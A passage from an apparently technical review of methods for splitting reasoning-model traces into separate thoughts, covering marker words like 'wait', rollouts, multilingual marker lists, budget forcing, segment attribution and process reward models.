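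Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational. Much else can happen in 384 tokens, so the rise might have come without the "wait". The method also needs a known answer made of digits and a trace that reaches it. For traces that end in a wrong answer, they report only the total number of "wait"s. Those traces matter most for underthinking, where the question is whether the model dropped a good idea at a given "wait".

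### Testing whether a switch changes the outcome

Sampling new continuations gives more direct evidence about what a sentence does. Bogdan and Macar look for "thought anchors", sentences with an unusually large influence on the rest of a trace. They have the model regenerate the trace 100 times from the start of a sentence and compare the final answers. If the answers change when the new sentence has a different meaning, the original sentence mattered.

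In their main example, a 14-billion-parameter model trained on R1's output has to work out how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It starts with a shortcut, multiplying five base-16 digits by four binary digits each to get 20. The correct answer is 19, because the first 6 is 0110 in binary and its leading zero doesn't count. In sentence 12 the model decides to recheck its answer. In sentence 13 it writes "Alternatively, maybe I can calculate the value of 66666₁₆ in decimal" and proposes finding the number of binary digits from that value. It notices the discrepancy in sentence 43 and explains it in sentence 66.

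In rollouts where a sentence with a different meaning replaced sentence 13, the model usually reached a wrong answer. So "Alternatively" introduced a real change of method here, and the right answer depended on that change. A rule that splits the trace at marker words would have split it in the right place if its list included "alternatively".

However, the effect may come from the proposal alone and not from the word "Alternatively". The test compares sentences that differ in meaning, so a rollout that suggested the same decimal calculation without the word might have worked just as well. The test also measures influence on the answer, which is different from a change of thought. If a model switches to a second valid method and reaches the same answer, the test would find little effect even though the switch was real.

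Bogdan and Macar do find a broader pattern on difficult mathematics problems, with this model and an 8-billion-parameter one. The sentences that matter most tend to organize the reasoning by making a plan or managing uncertainty, while the more numerous sentences that carry out calculations matter less. This gives some support to looking for boundaries near expressions of doubt and new plans. But using the test routinely to check boundaries would take a lot of computation, since at 100 rollouts per sentence, a trace of 469 sentences would need 46,900 rollouts.

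### Dividing traces without a marker list

Several methods don't use marker lists. They mostly produce units closer to steps than to thoughts, so anyone who wants thoughts has to group the units afterwards.

*Reasoning Jury* splits a trace at each blank line that follows sentence-ending punctuation, the rule that takes the least computation. This keeps an equation together with the sentence that introduces it if that sentence ends in a colon. But it also joins "33 + 20 = 53" to the next paragraph if the model left out the full stop, even when that paragraph opens with "Wait". The paper describes a specialized segmentation model as preferable and presents the rule as a substitute. Its experiments don't test the rule, because they score the judges on the step boundaries that came with the test sets.

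A language model can divide the text by meaning instead. Pardinas, Kamalloo and colleagues (2026), in *Apriel-Reasoner*, used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to divide traces by two versions of a 15-billion-parameter model, one before and one after reinforcement learning. Their prompt tells GPT-5.4 to treat the trace as a string and cut it into pieces that join up again exactly:

$$\text{source}_1 + \text{source}_2 + \cdots + \text{source}_N = \text{original trace}$$

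It must not correct, shorten or omit anything, and it must continue past the first statement of a final answer, because models often keep checking afterwards.

A program can check that the pieces match the original, which addresses the concern in *Reasoning Jury* that the model may alter the text. The boundaries can still change from one run to the next, since the prompt lets GPT-5.4 decide how large a step is. A perfect match also doesn't show whether the cuts fall in sensible places. Copying is slower and more expensive than a text search. The untrained version wrote an average of 16,600 tokens per problem on AIME 2025, and GPT-5.4 would have to write out nearly all of them again.

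The method can distinguish checks from switches. GPT-5.4 also sorted the steps into eight categories, including verification (checking a result) and backtracking (abandoning a failing line of reasoning for another). After training, verification made up 8.1% of steps and backtracking 6.4%. If both often begin with "Wait", a marker rule would count them together. Another 14.2% of steps were non-productive, meaning they repeated earlier results or contained filler.

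*ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) turns the trace into a graph. Each node is a sentence or part of one, with one of eight labels for its function, and each link between nodes has one of 14 labels for the relation between them. It would divide "Therefore, x should be 17, but I should double-check" into a calculation and a plan, which splitting at blank lines or at markers that begin a sentence would not do. A "verify" link connects a result to the plan to check it, and a "backtrack" link connects a plan to the one that replaces it, so readers don't have to infer these relations from a marker. Under the annotation guide, annotators should not label a sentence as a reflection just because it begins with "Wait", since the rest may be an ordinary fact.

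Using these graphs, Lee and colleagues found that models checked intermediate work an average of 19.1 times per trace and a final answer 6.1 times. They don't report how many of these checks began with a marker. If half did, a rule that splits traces at those markers would make about a dozen cuts per trace at checks alone. Their results also suggest that expressions of doubt carry information about correctness. On mathematics and science problems, 78.1% of the steps that received a positive comment from the model were correct, compared with 66.2% of those that received an uncertain comment and 45.6% of those that received a negative one.

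Lee and colleagues are unusual in measuring whether people agree about the structure of a trace. Four of them annotated 31 traces by QwQ-32B-Preview, with two people working independently on each. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the observed disagreement $D_o$ with the disagreement $D_e$ that one would expect by chance:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Agreement was 0.885 for the labels on nodes and 0.919 for the links. Because one person had divided all of the traces beforehand and everyone worked from that division, these figures show only that people can agree about what a piece of reasoning does once they know where it starts and ends. A reference for precision and recall requires people to put the boundaries in the same places, which these figures don't measure.

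Applying the scheme by hand to many traces would take too long, so Lee and colleagues automated it for 1,260 traces from five models. They measured the result with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Against the human annotations, the best models Lee and colleagues tried, both from Google's Gemini series, scored 0.865 on the node labels and only 0.646 on the links. When the researchers instead corrected 30 of the automatic annotations by hand, starting from the model's suggestions, the scores were 0.909 and 0.869. The links also require the most requests, because the program queries the model about one node at a time, which comes to roughly 247,700 requests for the full set. The researchers call the process costly and suggest using the finished graphs to train smaller models to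 do it.

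## How marker rules carry over between models and languages

The precision and recall of a marker rule depend on the traces as well as on the rule. If one model writes "But" to raise an objection and another often writes it without starting a new thought, the same rule makes more false cuts in the second model's traces. If a model reasons in Japanese, a list of English markers finds almost no boundaries.

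### The same list on traces from different models

The filler uses of "But" that led Wang and colleagues to narrow the Retro-Search list were most common in small distilled models, such as the 7-billion-parameter one distilled from R1. (A distilled model learns by imitating the traces of a stronger one.)

But many of their training traces came from stronger models, including R1 itself and QwQ-32B, so they also split those traces with the full Retro-Search list. This gave about 50% more segments, and they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model again on the result. Their method trains a model only on the segments that contribute most to the answer, so moving the boundaries changes what the model learns from. The table gives averages over six benchmarks. In greedy decoding, the model always writes the most probable token and gives one answer per question, while the sampled figures average several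 answers.

| Training material | Greedy accuracy | Greedy tokens | Sampled accuracy | Sampled tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole traces | 44.8% | 16,520 | 50.9% | 10,043 |
| Selected segments, narrowed list | 46.9% | 13,506 | 51.7% | 9,388 |
| Selected segments, Retro-Search list | 51.5% | 12,646 | 51.5% | 9,167 |

Wang and colleagues attribute the higher greedy score to the source of the traces. They argue that stronger models write fewer fillers, so cutting at "But" and "Hmm" separates real units of reasoning. This is plausible, but they didn't test it, and the sampled scores don't support it. The greedy score is also fragile. The six benchmarks count equally and AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so one more solution there raises the average by almost 0.6 points. The sampled score depends less on any single answer because it uses 32 answers to each of those problems.

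Even if the greedy gain is real, it may have little to do with these particular words. Shorter segments let the method select useful text more precisely wherever the cuts fall, and nobody tested an equal number of random cuts. The swap may have changed the position rule along with the words.

The full list probably makes too many cuts in the distilled model's traces, and the narrowed list may join separate thoughts in R1's, so using either list for both models could distort a comparison between them. If small distilled models write "But" as filler, that may explain some of the gap in keyword counts that Lu and colleagues found between R1 and a 7-billion-parameter model trained on its output.

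### Reflection without the words

Fillers reduce a marker rule's precision. Its recall falls when a model reconsiders its work without writing any of the listed words. Yu, Nakanishi and Cheng (2026) found that models can do this in *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning*. They suppressed about 30 words in the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter models distilled from R1, using two methods. In prompt suppression, they asked the model to use formal language and avoid the words. In token suppression, they blocked the model from generating them.

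Token suppression has to handle words that consist of several tokens. If "Alternatively" is the sequence 201, 305, 412, the program sets the logit of 412 to minus infinity whenever the model has just written 201 and 305. The model can still use each of the three tokens elsewhere.

| Model and condition | BIG-Bench Hard | MMLU-Pro | AIME 2024 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, no suppression | 28.0% | 7.7% | 15.1% | 78.6% |
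| 1.5B, prompt suppression | 33.1% | 9.4% | 6.7% | 78.2% |
| 1.5B, token suppression | 28.5% | 8.9% | 10.1% | 75.6% |
| 7B, no suppression | 63.7% | 38.7% | 21.6% | 91.2% |
| 7B, prompt suppression | 61.6% | 32.7% | 23.3% | 87.7% |
| 7B, token suppression | 66.0% | 41.5% | 23.4% | 89.5% |

BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU-Pro cover many kinds of reasoning and academic subjects, and GSM8K consists of school word problems. Token suppression helped the larger model on three benchmarks but hurt it on GSM8K. With 16 attempts per problem, the same model solved 58.8% of the AIME problems under token suppression and 48.1% without it.

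Yu and colleagues conclude that the markers are not uniformly necessary for reasoning. This seems right for the models they tested, but they limited responses to 4,096 tokens. Wang and colleagues gave the same 7-billion-parameter model up to 32,768 tokens and measured 54.2% on AIME, so many of the traces in Yu and colleagues' experiment probably reached the limit before finishing. If so, suppressing the markers could raise accuracy merely by making the model finish sooner. Their list is also much broader than most marker rules. It omits "but" and "however" but includes "I", "we", "Let" and "Using", so banning it affects much more than expressions of doubt. Accuracy was usually lower when Yu and colleagues banned random words or equally frequent ones instead, so the choice of words matters to some extent.

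Yu and colleagues had GPT-5.4-mini sort the responses by whether the model checked its work during the reasoning, after reaching an answer, or not at all. On GSM8K, almost all of the 7-billion-parameter model's reflective responses stayed reflective under token suppression. In an example about apple trees, the model first gets 170, then writes "There must be a mistake in my understanding. Rereading the problem:" and arrives at 350. The narrowed list from Wang and colleagues would match nothing in the printed excerpt. The Retro-Search list would match a "But" when the model explains its error afterwards, which is too late to mark where the model began to reconsider.

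Prompt suppression had nearly the opposite effect on the same model and benchmark, and many reflective responses became unreflective. Yet on MMLU-Pro, asking models to avoid the words sometimes made them use "wait" more often. The words and the behavior can evidently vary separately, so a drop in markers after a change of prompt or training doesn't show that a model reconsiders less. A single model classified the responses, and the classification concerns checking, which is broader than switching thoughts.

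### Differences between model families

Most of the evidence so far comes from R1 and its offshoots. In *ReasonOps*, Lee, Queen and Zou (2026) compared 44,662 traces from 12 models in 6 families. They sorted common three-word sentence openings into seven groups by meaning. The backtracking group includes openings such as "wait no" and "wait let me", and the hypothesizing group includes "alternatively perhaps".

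Every model used all seven groups, but in different proportions. Moonshot's Kimi models relied heavily on openings like "we need to", while Claude Haiku, Claude Sonnet and Grok-3-Mini favored openings like "I need to" and "looking at". A classifier that used these habits, thousands of individual phrases and the length of the trace could name the model behind a trace 79.9% of the time, compared with 8.3% by guessing. Markers alone might not identify a model so well.

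The classifier attributed 41% of the traces from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, and 29% of the Qwen model's traces to the Llama model. Llama and Qwen come from different companies, but DeepSeek had distilled both of these models from R1. The style of a trace therefore seems to depend more on the traces a model learned from than on its base model. A rule adjusted for one model distilled from R1 should be more likely to work on another than on Kimi, though the fillers that Wang and colleagues noticed suggest that even distilled models don't use the words quite as R1 does.

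Marker words that models share can still be poor boundaries between thoughts. Lee, Queen and Zou had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge how far each change of course went in traces on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Of 1,294 backtracking events, 85.4% rechecked a single calculation or claim, 12.8% reopened part of the problem, and 1.6% abandoned the strategy. A rule that cut at each of these events would have a precision of 1.6% if only a new strategy counts as a new thought, or 14.4% if reopening part of the problem also counts. Of 192 hypothesizing events, about three (1.6%) involved a new strategy. That group includes phrases such as "so perhaps" as well as "alternatively", so the figure isn't a fair test of "alternatively" alone. The figures might be higher for competition mathematics, where a problem often has several possible methods.

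Lists for newer models tend to be long, but one word can still account for most of the matches. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) counts backtracking phrases in chemistry traces, including traces by Moonshot's Kimi K3. "Wait" accounts for 87% of the matches in its main category, so the paper also calculates every rate without that word. It uses the list only to compare conditions, because nobody had yet checked the matches against human labels. Some matches may be false because of the subject matter, since the list includes "reverse", which in chemistry often refers to the direction of a reaction.

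### When only a summary is available

A marker rule needs the trace itself, but some providers show only a summary. Whoever or whatever wrote the summary chose its wording and paragraphs, so splitting it at "wait" would count how often the word appears in the summary, not in the trace.

Work on Greek suggests that rewriting a trace can remove its backtracking. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes an effort to produce Greek traces for training a model. When the researchers asked a language model to translate existing traces, it returned tidy summaries, so they had it solve the questions afresh in Greek instead. They selected traces partly by whether they contained backtracking markers, on the grounds that a written-up solution never backtracks. A provider's summary may well lose the same material, depending on its instructions.

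One can still list the approaches that a summary mentions, and perhaps their order, but one cannot count the switches or measure the length of an abandoned thought. One also cannot run rollouts from the summary, because the model wrote its answer after the full trace and never continued from the summary. ReasonOps has a related uncertainty, because Lee, Queen and Zou collected raw tokens from the other models but obtained the Claude traces through Anthropic's interface. If that interface returned summaries, the classifier partly learned to recognize the summarizer.

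### Why translating a list is not enough

The right marker list depends on the language the model reasons in, which may differ from the language of the question. *Crosslingual Reasoning through Test-Time Scaling* (Yong, Adilazuarda and colleagues, 2025) studied the s1.1 models, whose training traces were all in English. When asked mathematics questions in Japanese, Russian, Thai or Chinese, the models still wrote at least 92.5% of their sentences entirely in English. They mostly used the question's language to quote phrases from the question and discuss their meaning. An English list is appropriate for these traces, and a Japanese one would find little except quotations. On Russian questions, the models sometimes switched language for whole sentences and then switched back, so those traces need both an English and a Russian list.

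A model can also reason entirely in Japanese. Yong and colleagues print such a trace for the problem about bolts of fibre for a robe. The model soon reaches the right answer, 3, then continues with "でも待って" ("but wait") and rereads the question. Two paragraphs later it starts again with "待って" ("wait"). In between, it expresses doubt in other ways, such as "これでいいのかな" ("is this all right, I wonder"). The printed part contains "待って" twice and "でも" ("but") seven times, and the answer never changes. Splitting the trace where a paragraph starts with "待って" gives one cut, while searching for either word anywhere gives nine matches.

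Parts of an English rule also fail in Japanese for technical reasons. Japanese has no capital letters to mark the start of a sentence. It also doesn't put spaces between words, so `\b` in a regular expression no longer finds where a word starts. With the usual settings, `\b待って\b` misses "でも待って" because the regex treats the whole string as one word. Without `\b`, the search also matches "待っている" ("is waiting"), which could appear in any problem about a queue.

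Everyday meanings cause similar problems in other languages. In Chinese, "等等" can mean "wait" or "and so on", and "等" also begins "等于" ("equals"), so a search for "等" alone would split a mathematical trace wherever "等于" appears. Spanish "espera" can mean "wait" or "she waits". Shared spellings can also mislead language-identification software. Yong and colleagues' software misidentified the German "also", which means "therefore", as English.

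A marker list also needs several equivalents for each entry. French has "attends", "attendez" and "un instant" for "wait", and which of them a model uses most depends on the traces it was trained on, so it can't be looked up in a dictionary.

Rules that suppress or insert a word also depend on how the model tokenizes it. "Wait", "wait" and the same word with a space in front are different tokens, so Yu and colleagues suppressed both capitalized and lower-case forms. *Test-Time Scaling of Reasoning Models for Machine Translation* (2025) inserts "wait" by overriding a single token when the model tries to stop. This works only if the chosen word is one token, and its equivalent in another language may be several.

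Token counts aren't comparable across languages either. Yong and colleagues found that reasoning in Swahili took about 3.5 times as much computation as reasoning in French on the same problems, and they think this is mainly because the tokenizer splits Swahili words into more tokens. The number of markers per 1,000 tokens would therefore be lower in Swahili even if the model used just as many markers on each problem.

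Some differences in marker counts may reflect real differences in how often models reconsider. According to *The Reasoning Lingua Franca* (2025), QwQ-32B backtracked less often on school mathematics when it reasoned in the language of the question than when it reasoned in English. On a matched biology question in *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026), a case study on Japanese, Qwen-3 backtracked openly while CAT-Thinking gave a much shorter trace, and both answered correctly. If a translated list finds fewer markers, the model may be reconsidering less or the list may be missing more, and only labeled boundaries can distinguish the two.

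The two tests that come closest to evaluating a marker rule on non-English traces don't check where the thoughts begin, so they give no precision or recall for the rule. In *What Makes Good Multilingual Reasoning?* (2026), people reviewed French traces that were already divided into steps and judged whether each step had the right label. Peng and colleagues tested their English-trained models on Chinese exam questions and measured accuracy and length.

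### Inserting "Wait" outside English

There is more evidence about inserting markers than about finding them. In budget forcing, researchers add "Wait" when a model is about to stop reasoning, so that it continues. Yong and colleagues did this once per trace, on 250 school mathematics problems in each of 11 languages, including English.

| Size of s1.1 model | Accuracy without "Wait" | Accuracy with "Wait" | Tokens without | Tokens with |
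|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 59.1% | 59.8% | 4,813 | 5,367 |
| 7B | 72.2% | 71.7% | 3,767 | 4,364 |
| 14B | 80.9% | 81.0% | 1,913 | 2,352 |
| 32B | 84.5% | 84.8% | 1,682 | 2,610 |

The extra tokens brought almost no overall gain in accuracy, which rose in some languages and fell in others. With the largest model, Swahili rose from 66.8% to 70.8% (ten more problems solved), while Russian fell from 91.2% to 88.8%. With the 7-billion-parameter model, Swahili fell. English dropped slightly for three of the four model sizes, so there is no sign that the extra tokens helped English but not other languages. Yong and colleagues suggest that the traces were already long enough.

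Son, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Linguistic Generalizability of Test-Time Scaling in Mathematical Reasoning*, seem at first to have found the opposite for English. They tested a 1.5-billion-parameter model on AIME 2024 problems translated into 55 languages. If the model finished early, they cut its text at the last line break and added "Wait...". Once it had used 90% of its token budget, they made it answer. Raising the budget from 2,048 tokens to 8,192 raised the English score by 20 points. Scores in the other languages rose by an average of only 1.9 points, and those in Latvian and Romanian fell.

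However, Son and colleagues changed the whole budget. A larger budget also lets the model finish traces that the program would otherwise have cut off, and the experiment doesn't separate this from the effect of "Wait...". Twenty points in English is only six problems out of 30. The training questions were in 14 languages, but their traces stayed in English, so the experiment provides little evidence about a model that reasons in Latvian.

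Yong and colleagues think the model was too small. When they raised the token limit from 500 to 8,000, their 1.5-billion-parameter model gained 1.8 points outside English, while their 14-billion-parameter model gained 9.4. This is good evidence that larger models can use a higher limit in other languages. But they tested school problems, which are much easier than AIME, so size may not be the whole explanation. Their gains also came from raising the limit, without inserting a word.

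Yong and colleagues also tried adding a translated "Wait" after the model had finished reasoning in English, to make it continue in the other language, but it seldom did. For the largest model, they report that 19.4% of the output was in the intended language, but that average includes English, which scores 100%. Without English, the average is about 11%, and individual languages range from 48.4% for German to zero for Swahili and Thai, with Japanese at 29.2%. The measure may also count the English text before the inserted word, which would understate the effect. Accuracy hardly changed, rising from 87.4% to 87.8%.

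A translated first sentence worked far better. When the trace opened with the equivalent of "Okay, let me try to figure this out", 96.2% of the output was in the intended language, although accuracy in the four less-resourced languages (Bengali, Swahili, Telugu and Thai) fell from 80.8% to 75.7%. Near the end of a trace, the text already written seems to affect the output language more than one foreign word does. *Multilingual Test-Time Scaling via Initial Thought Transfer* (2025) instead inserts a full sentence in the target language, such as "Let me re-think my reasoning from scratch". This is a stronger instruction, but it also changes the meaning, since "wait" isn't an instruction to start over.

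### Adapting a rule to a new model

Adapting a rule requires some hand labeling, but much less than marking every trace. The procedure below combines parts of the methods described above.

1. **Sample traces.** They should come from the model, language and kind of task that the rule is for. Set some aside for the final measurement, because a rule tends to score too well on the traces that shaped it.
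2. **Collect candidates from the traces.** Lee, Queen and Zou kept the three-word openings that occurred in at least 100 traces and on at least three benchmarks, and that consisted of common words. This gave 5,464 openings in under three minutes on one processor core, and would reveal that a model prefers "hold on" to "wait". For Japanese or Chinese, a program must first divide the text into words, or count openings by characters.
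3. **Label boundaries.** Write down whether a check within the same method counts as a new thought, then have two people mark the changes independently. They should read whole stretches of trace, including steps without any candidate word. Otherwise nobody will find the switches that the list misses.
4. **Measure both errors.** Suppose $N_m$ steps open with a listed marker and $N_u$ steps don't. If a share $p$ of the first group and a share $q$ of the second really begin a new thought, precision is $p$ and

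$$\text{recall} = \frac{p N_m}{p N_m + q N_u}$$

If $p$ = 60% of 1,000 marked steps and $q$ = 2% of 9,000 unmarked steps begin a new thought, the rule makes 600 correct cuts and misses 180 changes. Recall is 77%, and the traces contain 780 changes where the rule counts 1,000. If $q$ is 6%, recall is only 53% and there are 1,140 changes. Because a small error in $q$ has such a large effect, 200 unmarked steps are too few to estimate it. They would contain only about four changes at a rate of 2%, so a thousand or more would be safer. The marker list, including rules for position, capitals and spelling variants, should be fixed before the main analysis begins. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* fixed its list before running any interventions. Equal numbers of cuts can stand for very different numbers of thoughts, so a comparison of two models should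 estimate $p$ and $q$ for each and use $pN_m + qN_u$, where $N_m$ and $N_u$ are the numbers of marked and unmarked steps. Comparisons across languages should divide by the number of steps or sentences, because tokens differ too much in size.

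## Scoring and training on the separate thoughts

A misplaced boundary may do little harm if a researcher only restarts the model from each boundary. It does more harm when each piece of the trace receives its own score, because the score can then reward a mistake or penalize a sound idea.

### Voting over the answers from each cut

Hammoud and colleagues take a vote over the answers that a model reaches when it continues from the end of each subthought. The original trace comes from greedy decoding. If a marker rule divides it into $n$ subthoughts and $A_j$ is the answer from continuation $j$, the vote selects

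$$A_{\text{mode}} = \arg\max_a \sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[A_j = a]$$

In a tie, the answer that appeared first wins. If the original trace ended in 52 and six continuations gave 53, 47, 47, 52, 47 and 52, the vote would return 47.

They tried this with seven open models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, and compared the vote with the answer at the end of the original trace. They produced the continuations once greedily and once by random sampling. The largest gain was 13.3 percentage points on AIME 2024 and 10 points on AIME 2025. Each test has only 30 problems, so these gains are four problems and three. Accuracy fell by two problems for one small model and by one problem for QwQ-32B. (Hammoud and colleagues also write that they never saw a right original answer lose the vote to a wrong one, which can't be true if accuracy fell.)

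A wide spread of answers may also be a sign that the original trace is wrong. Hammoud and colleagues measure the spread with entropy, this time over the $n$ answers and with logarithms to base 2. Ten answers split eight to two have an entropy of 0.72, and ten split evenly among five values have 2.32. Average entropy was lower on problems that the original trace got right. This fits the idea that a model that keeps changing its answer is struggling, but averages don't show how many wrong answers a given threshold would catch. Part of the difference may also come from the number of cuts, because entropy can't exceed $\log_2 n$, and Wang and colleagues found that wrong traces usually have more segments than right ones for the same question.

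The method needs one continuation per subthought. Hammoud and colleagues don't report the total compute, but they allow each continuation up to 8,192 new tokens, so a trace with 30 subthoughts could require another 245,760. The same number of tokens would be enough for 30 independent traces, and voting over independent traces is an established technique called self-consistency. Hammoud and colleagues mention self-consistency but don't compare their method with it.

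They also didn't test cuts at blank lines or at random places, so their results don't show that the markers caused the gain. The token limit may explain it instead. The limit also applied to the original traces, and Peng and colleagues found that a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 averaged 11,273 tokens on AIME 2024. Many original traces probably stopped before reaching an answer, in which case another model had to pick the most likely number from the unfinished work. A continuation from a late cut starts with a new token allowance and can finish.

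The greedy continuations are also puzzling because their answers differed from the original ones. Greedy decoding involves no random choice, so a model given its own earlier text should continue it exactly as before. Something else must have changed, such as the prompt around the partial trace, the token allowance or small numerical effects in the software. One of the 10-point gains on AIME 2025 came from greedy continuations. Cutting traces at random points might work about as well as cutting them at reflection markers, but only an experiment with equal budgets could test this.

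### Measuring what each segment contributes

Wang and colleagues test whether a segment matters using integrated gradients, a general technique for tracing a model's output back to its input. Another method is to delete the segment and see whether the answer changes, but they object that the answer often stays the same because the later text still contains whatever followed from the segment.

A model represents each token as a list of numbers. Wang and colleagues start from numbers that carry no information, typically those of a padding token, and turn them into the real ones in 50 equal steps. At each step they calculate how strongly the model's prediction of the correct answer would respond to a small change in each number. The average response, multiplied by the distance the number has moved, is its attribution:

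$$\text{IG}_i(x) \approx (x_i - x_i') \cdot \frac{1}{J} \sum_{j=1}^{J} \frac{\partial F\left(x' + \frac{j}{J}(x - x')\right)}{\partial x_i}$$

Here $x_i$ is the number's actual value, $x_i'$ its starting value, $F$ the model's output and $J$ the number of steps. A token's attribution is the sum of the values for all its numbers. It is positive if the token made the correct answer more likely and negative if the token made that answer less likely.

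For a segment $S$ with tokens $o_1$ to $o_N$, they then calculate two measures:

$$\text{Strength}(S) = \frac{\sum_n |\text{IG}(o_n)|}{\sqrt{N}} \qquad \text{Consistency}(S) = \frac{\left|\sum_n \text{IG}(o_n)\right|}{\sum_n |\text{IG}(o_n)|}$$

Four tokens with attributions of −2, −1, +2 and +2 have a strength of 7/2, or 3.5, and a consistency of 1/7, or 0.14. Strength ignores the sign because a failed attempt can temporarily lower the probability of the right answer and still lead to the solution. A consistency near 1 counts against a segment. Wang and colleagues found that segments whose token attributions all have the same sign tend to restate a known answer or go badly wrong, while segments with mixed signs more often contain real reconsideration.

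They applied the measures to traces by the 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1. From 32 traces per question, they used the shortest correct one and the shortest incorrect one. In both groups, 30 to 40% of the segments accounted for 80% of the total strength. They called a segment important if it was among these strong segments and its consistency was not extreme. In the correct traces, a language model judged that 49% of the unimportant segments were left unfinished, compared with 26% of the important ones. Unimportant segments also repeated earlier text more often.

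This looks like evidence that models abandon many ideas that contribute little, but the marker rule may have produced some of it. A false cut in the middle of a calculation leaves a segment that looks unfinished even though the model went on to finish the work. Segments that break off are also often short, which puts them at a disadvantage because strength would grow with $\sqrt{N}$ even if every token had the same attribution.

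About 40% of the important segments come after the first segment that reaches the right answer, while 57% of the unimportant ones come before it. If a third of all segments are important, then roughly 34% of the segments before the first right answer are important, compared with 31% of those after it. Text that looks like overthinking can therefore still affect how likely the model is to give the right answer. Much of it is still dispensable, because 72% of the segments that Wang and colleagues rejected for high consistency came after the first right answer.

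### Training only on the selected segments

For training, Wang and colleagues rank the segments by strength and keep the strongest until these hold 70% of the total. They drop any with a consistency above 0.8, and always add the first and last segments. The model in training still reads the whole trace, but it learns to predict only the tokens in the selected segments:

$$L = -\frac{\sum_t I(o_t) \log P(o_t \mid o_{<t}, q)}{\sum_t I(o_t)}$$

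$I(o_t)$ is 1 for a token in a selected segment and 0 for any other, and $q$ is the question. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model from the list-swap experiment, training on selected segments gave higher average accuracy than training on whole traces, by 2.1 points in greedy decoding and 0.8 in sampling. The table gives the results for three larger models, with the result of training on whole traces before each arrow and the result of training on selected segments after it.

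| Model | Greedy accuracy | Greedy tokens | Sampled accuracy | Sampled tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B distilled from R1 | 62.1% → 64.5% | 9,693 → 8,499 | 65.5% → 65.8% | 7,934 → 7,709 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 44.2% → 45.6% | 10,317 → 9,852 | 43.4% → 45.0% | 9,902 → 9,195 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 30.4% → 33.8% | 17,474 → 16,005 | 33.0% → 33.5% | 15,067 → 14,669 |

Wang and colleagues report improvements of up to 4.7% in accuracy and 18% in length. Both are relative improvements for the 1.5-billion-parameter model with greedy decoding, where solving four more AIME problems is enough to raise the average by 2.2 points. The gains with sampling, between 0.3 and 1.6 points, are more trustworthy. They are small, but both accuracy and length improved for every model.

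Unlike Hammoud and colleagues, they included a random control. The 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 50.8% in sampling when trained on a random third of the segments, compared with 50.9% for whole traces and 51.7% for the selected segments. Training on everything up to the first right answer gave 51.0%. So choosing the right segments seems to help a little. Choosing single tokens by attribution gave 50.8%, which suggests that keeping larger units together also helps. Deleting the unselected segments outright shortened responses more but reduced accuracy to 49.2%.

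The control randomizes which segments the model learns from but keeps the same cuts, so it doesn't show that markers are better places to cut than, say, every fifth blank line.

### Chunks that end in an answer

Researchers can also use markers to make a first division and then correct it with other information. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) start a new chunk at any paragraph that contains one of seven expressions: "wait", "double-check", "alternatively", "make sure", "another way", "verify" or "to confirm". They then use Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to find any answer to the problem in each chunk and compare it with the correct one. They merge each chunk without an answer into the nearest chunk that has one. The final chunks therefore depend on answers as much as on markers, and the merging removes many false cuts.

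Zhang and colleagues take the model's hidden state at the last token of each merged chunk, the internal numbers from which the model computes the next token. They train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from these numbers whether the chunk's answer is right. The probes predicted correctness fairly well on mathematics, and a linear probe was often enough.

They then used a probe to decide when an 8-billion-parameter distilled model could stop reasoning on competition problems. Stopping at the first answer with a predicted probability of being correct above 85% saved about 24% of the tokens and lowered accuracy from 88.6% to 88.2%. A 90% threshold saved 19% without changing accuracy. For a similar number of tokens, stopping after a fixed number of chunks gave about 82.5% accuracy, compared with 87.4% for the probe. They measured these savings by cutting complete traces short. A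 live system would also have to recognize the end of each chunk as the model writes it.

### Units for process reward models

Most process reward models learned from short solutions without backtracking, in which one error usually makes the later steps wrong. Reasoning models often recover from errors, which makes the scores less reliable. *Beyond the First Error* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2025) tested three reward models on two sets of solutions with correct final answers, one with no mistakes and one in which each solution contained a mistake and its correction.

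| Reward model | Accepted, no errors | Accepted, corrected error |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 98% | 88% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 93% | 59% |
| MathShepherd-PRM-7B | 79% | 27% |

*Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (2025) describes the same weakness on traces with "aha" corrections. Larger process reward models did worse on these traces than smaller ones, possibly because they had learned more thoroughly to assume that a trace cannot recover from an error.

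Rollouts have the opposite fault, since they can give a wrong step a high score. In the invented trace about multiples of 3 and 5, the count of 53 is wrong, but a model that continues from there may well correct it and reach 47. The score also depends on which model continues. When Yang and colleagues labeled the same steps with rollouts from two models, the labels agreed on only 79% of the steps, and on a smaller share in long solutions. Labeling about a million steps this way took 23,040 GPU hours.

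They therefore changed both the units and the labels. They argue that splitting at blank lines breaks up the meaning and creates too many steps, so they replaced all line breaks with spaces and had a language model divide about 2,000 traces afresh. They then trained a generator on these traces so that it writes its own separators. A reasoning model labeled a step wrong if it builds on an earlier error, and right if it corrects the error or starts a sound new approach. The resulting reward model classified steps with an F1 score of 0.828, compared with 0.768 for the best alternative. However, the test traces came from the same generator and had the same kind of steps, so the reward model might do less well on traces divided by others.

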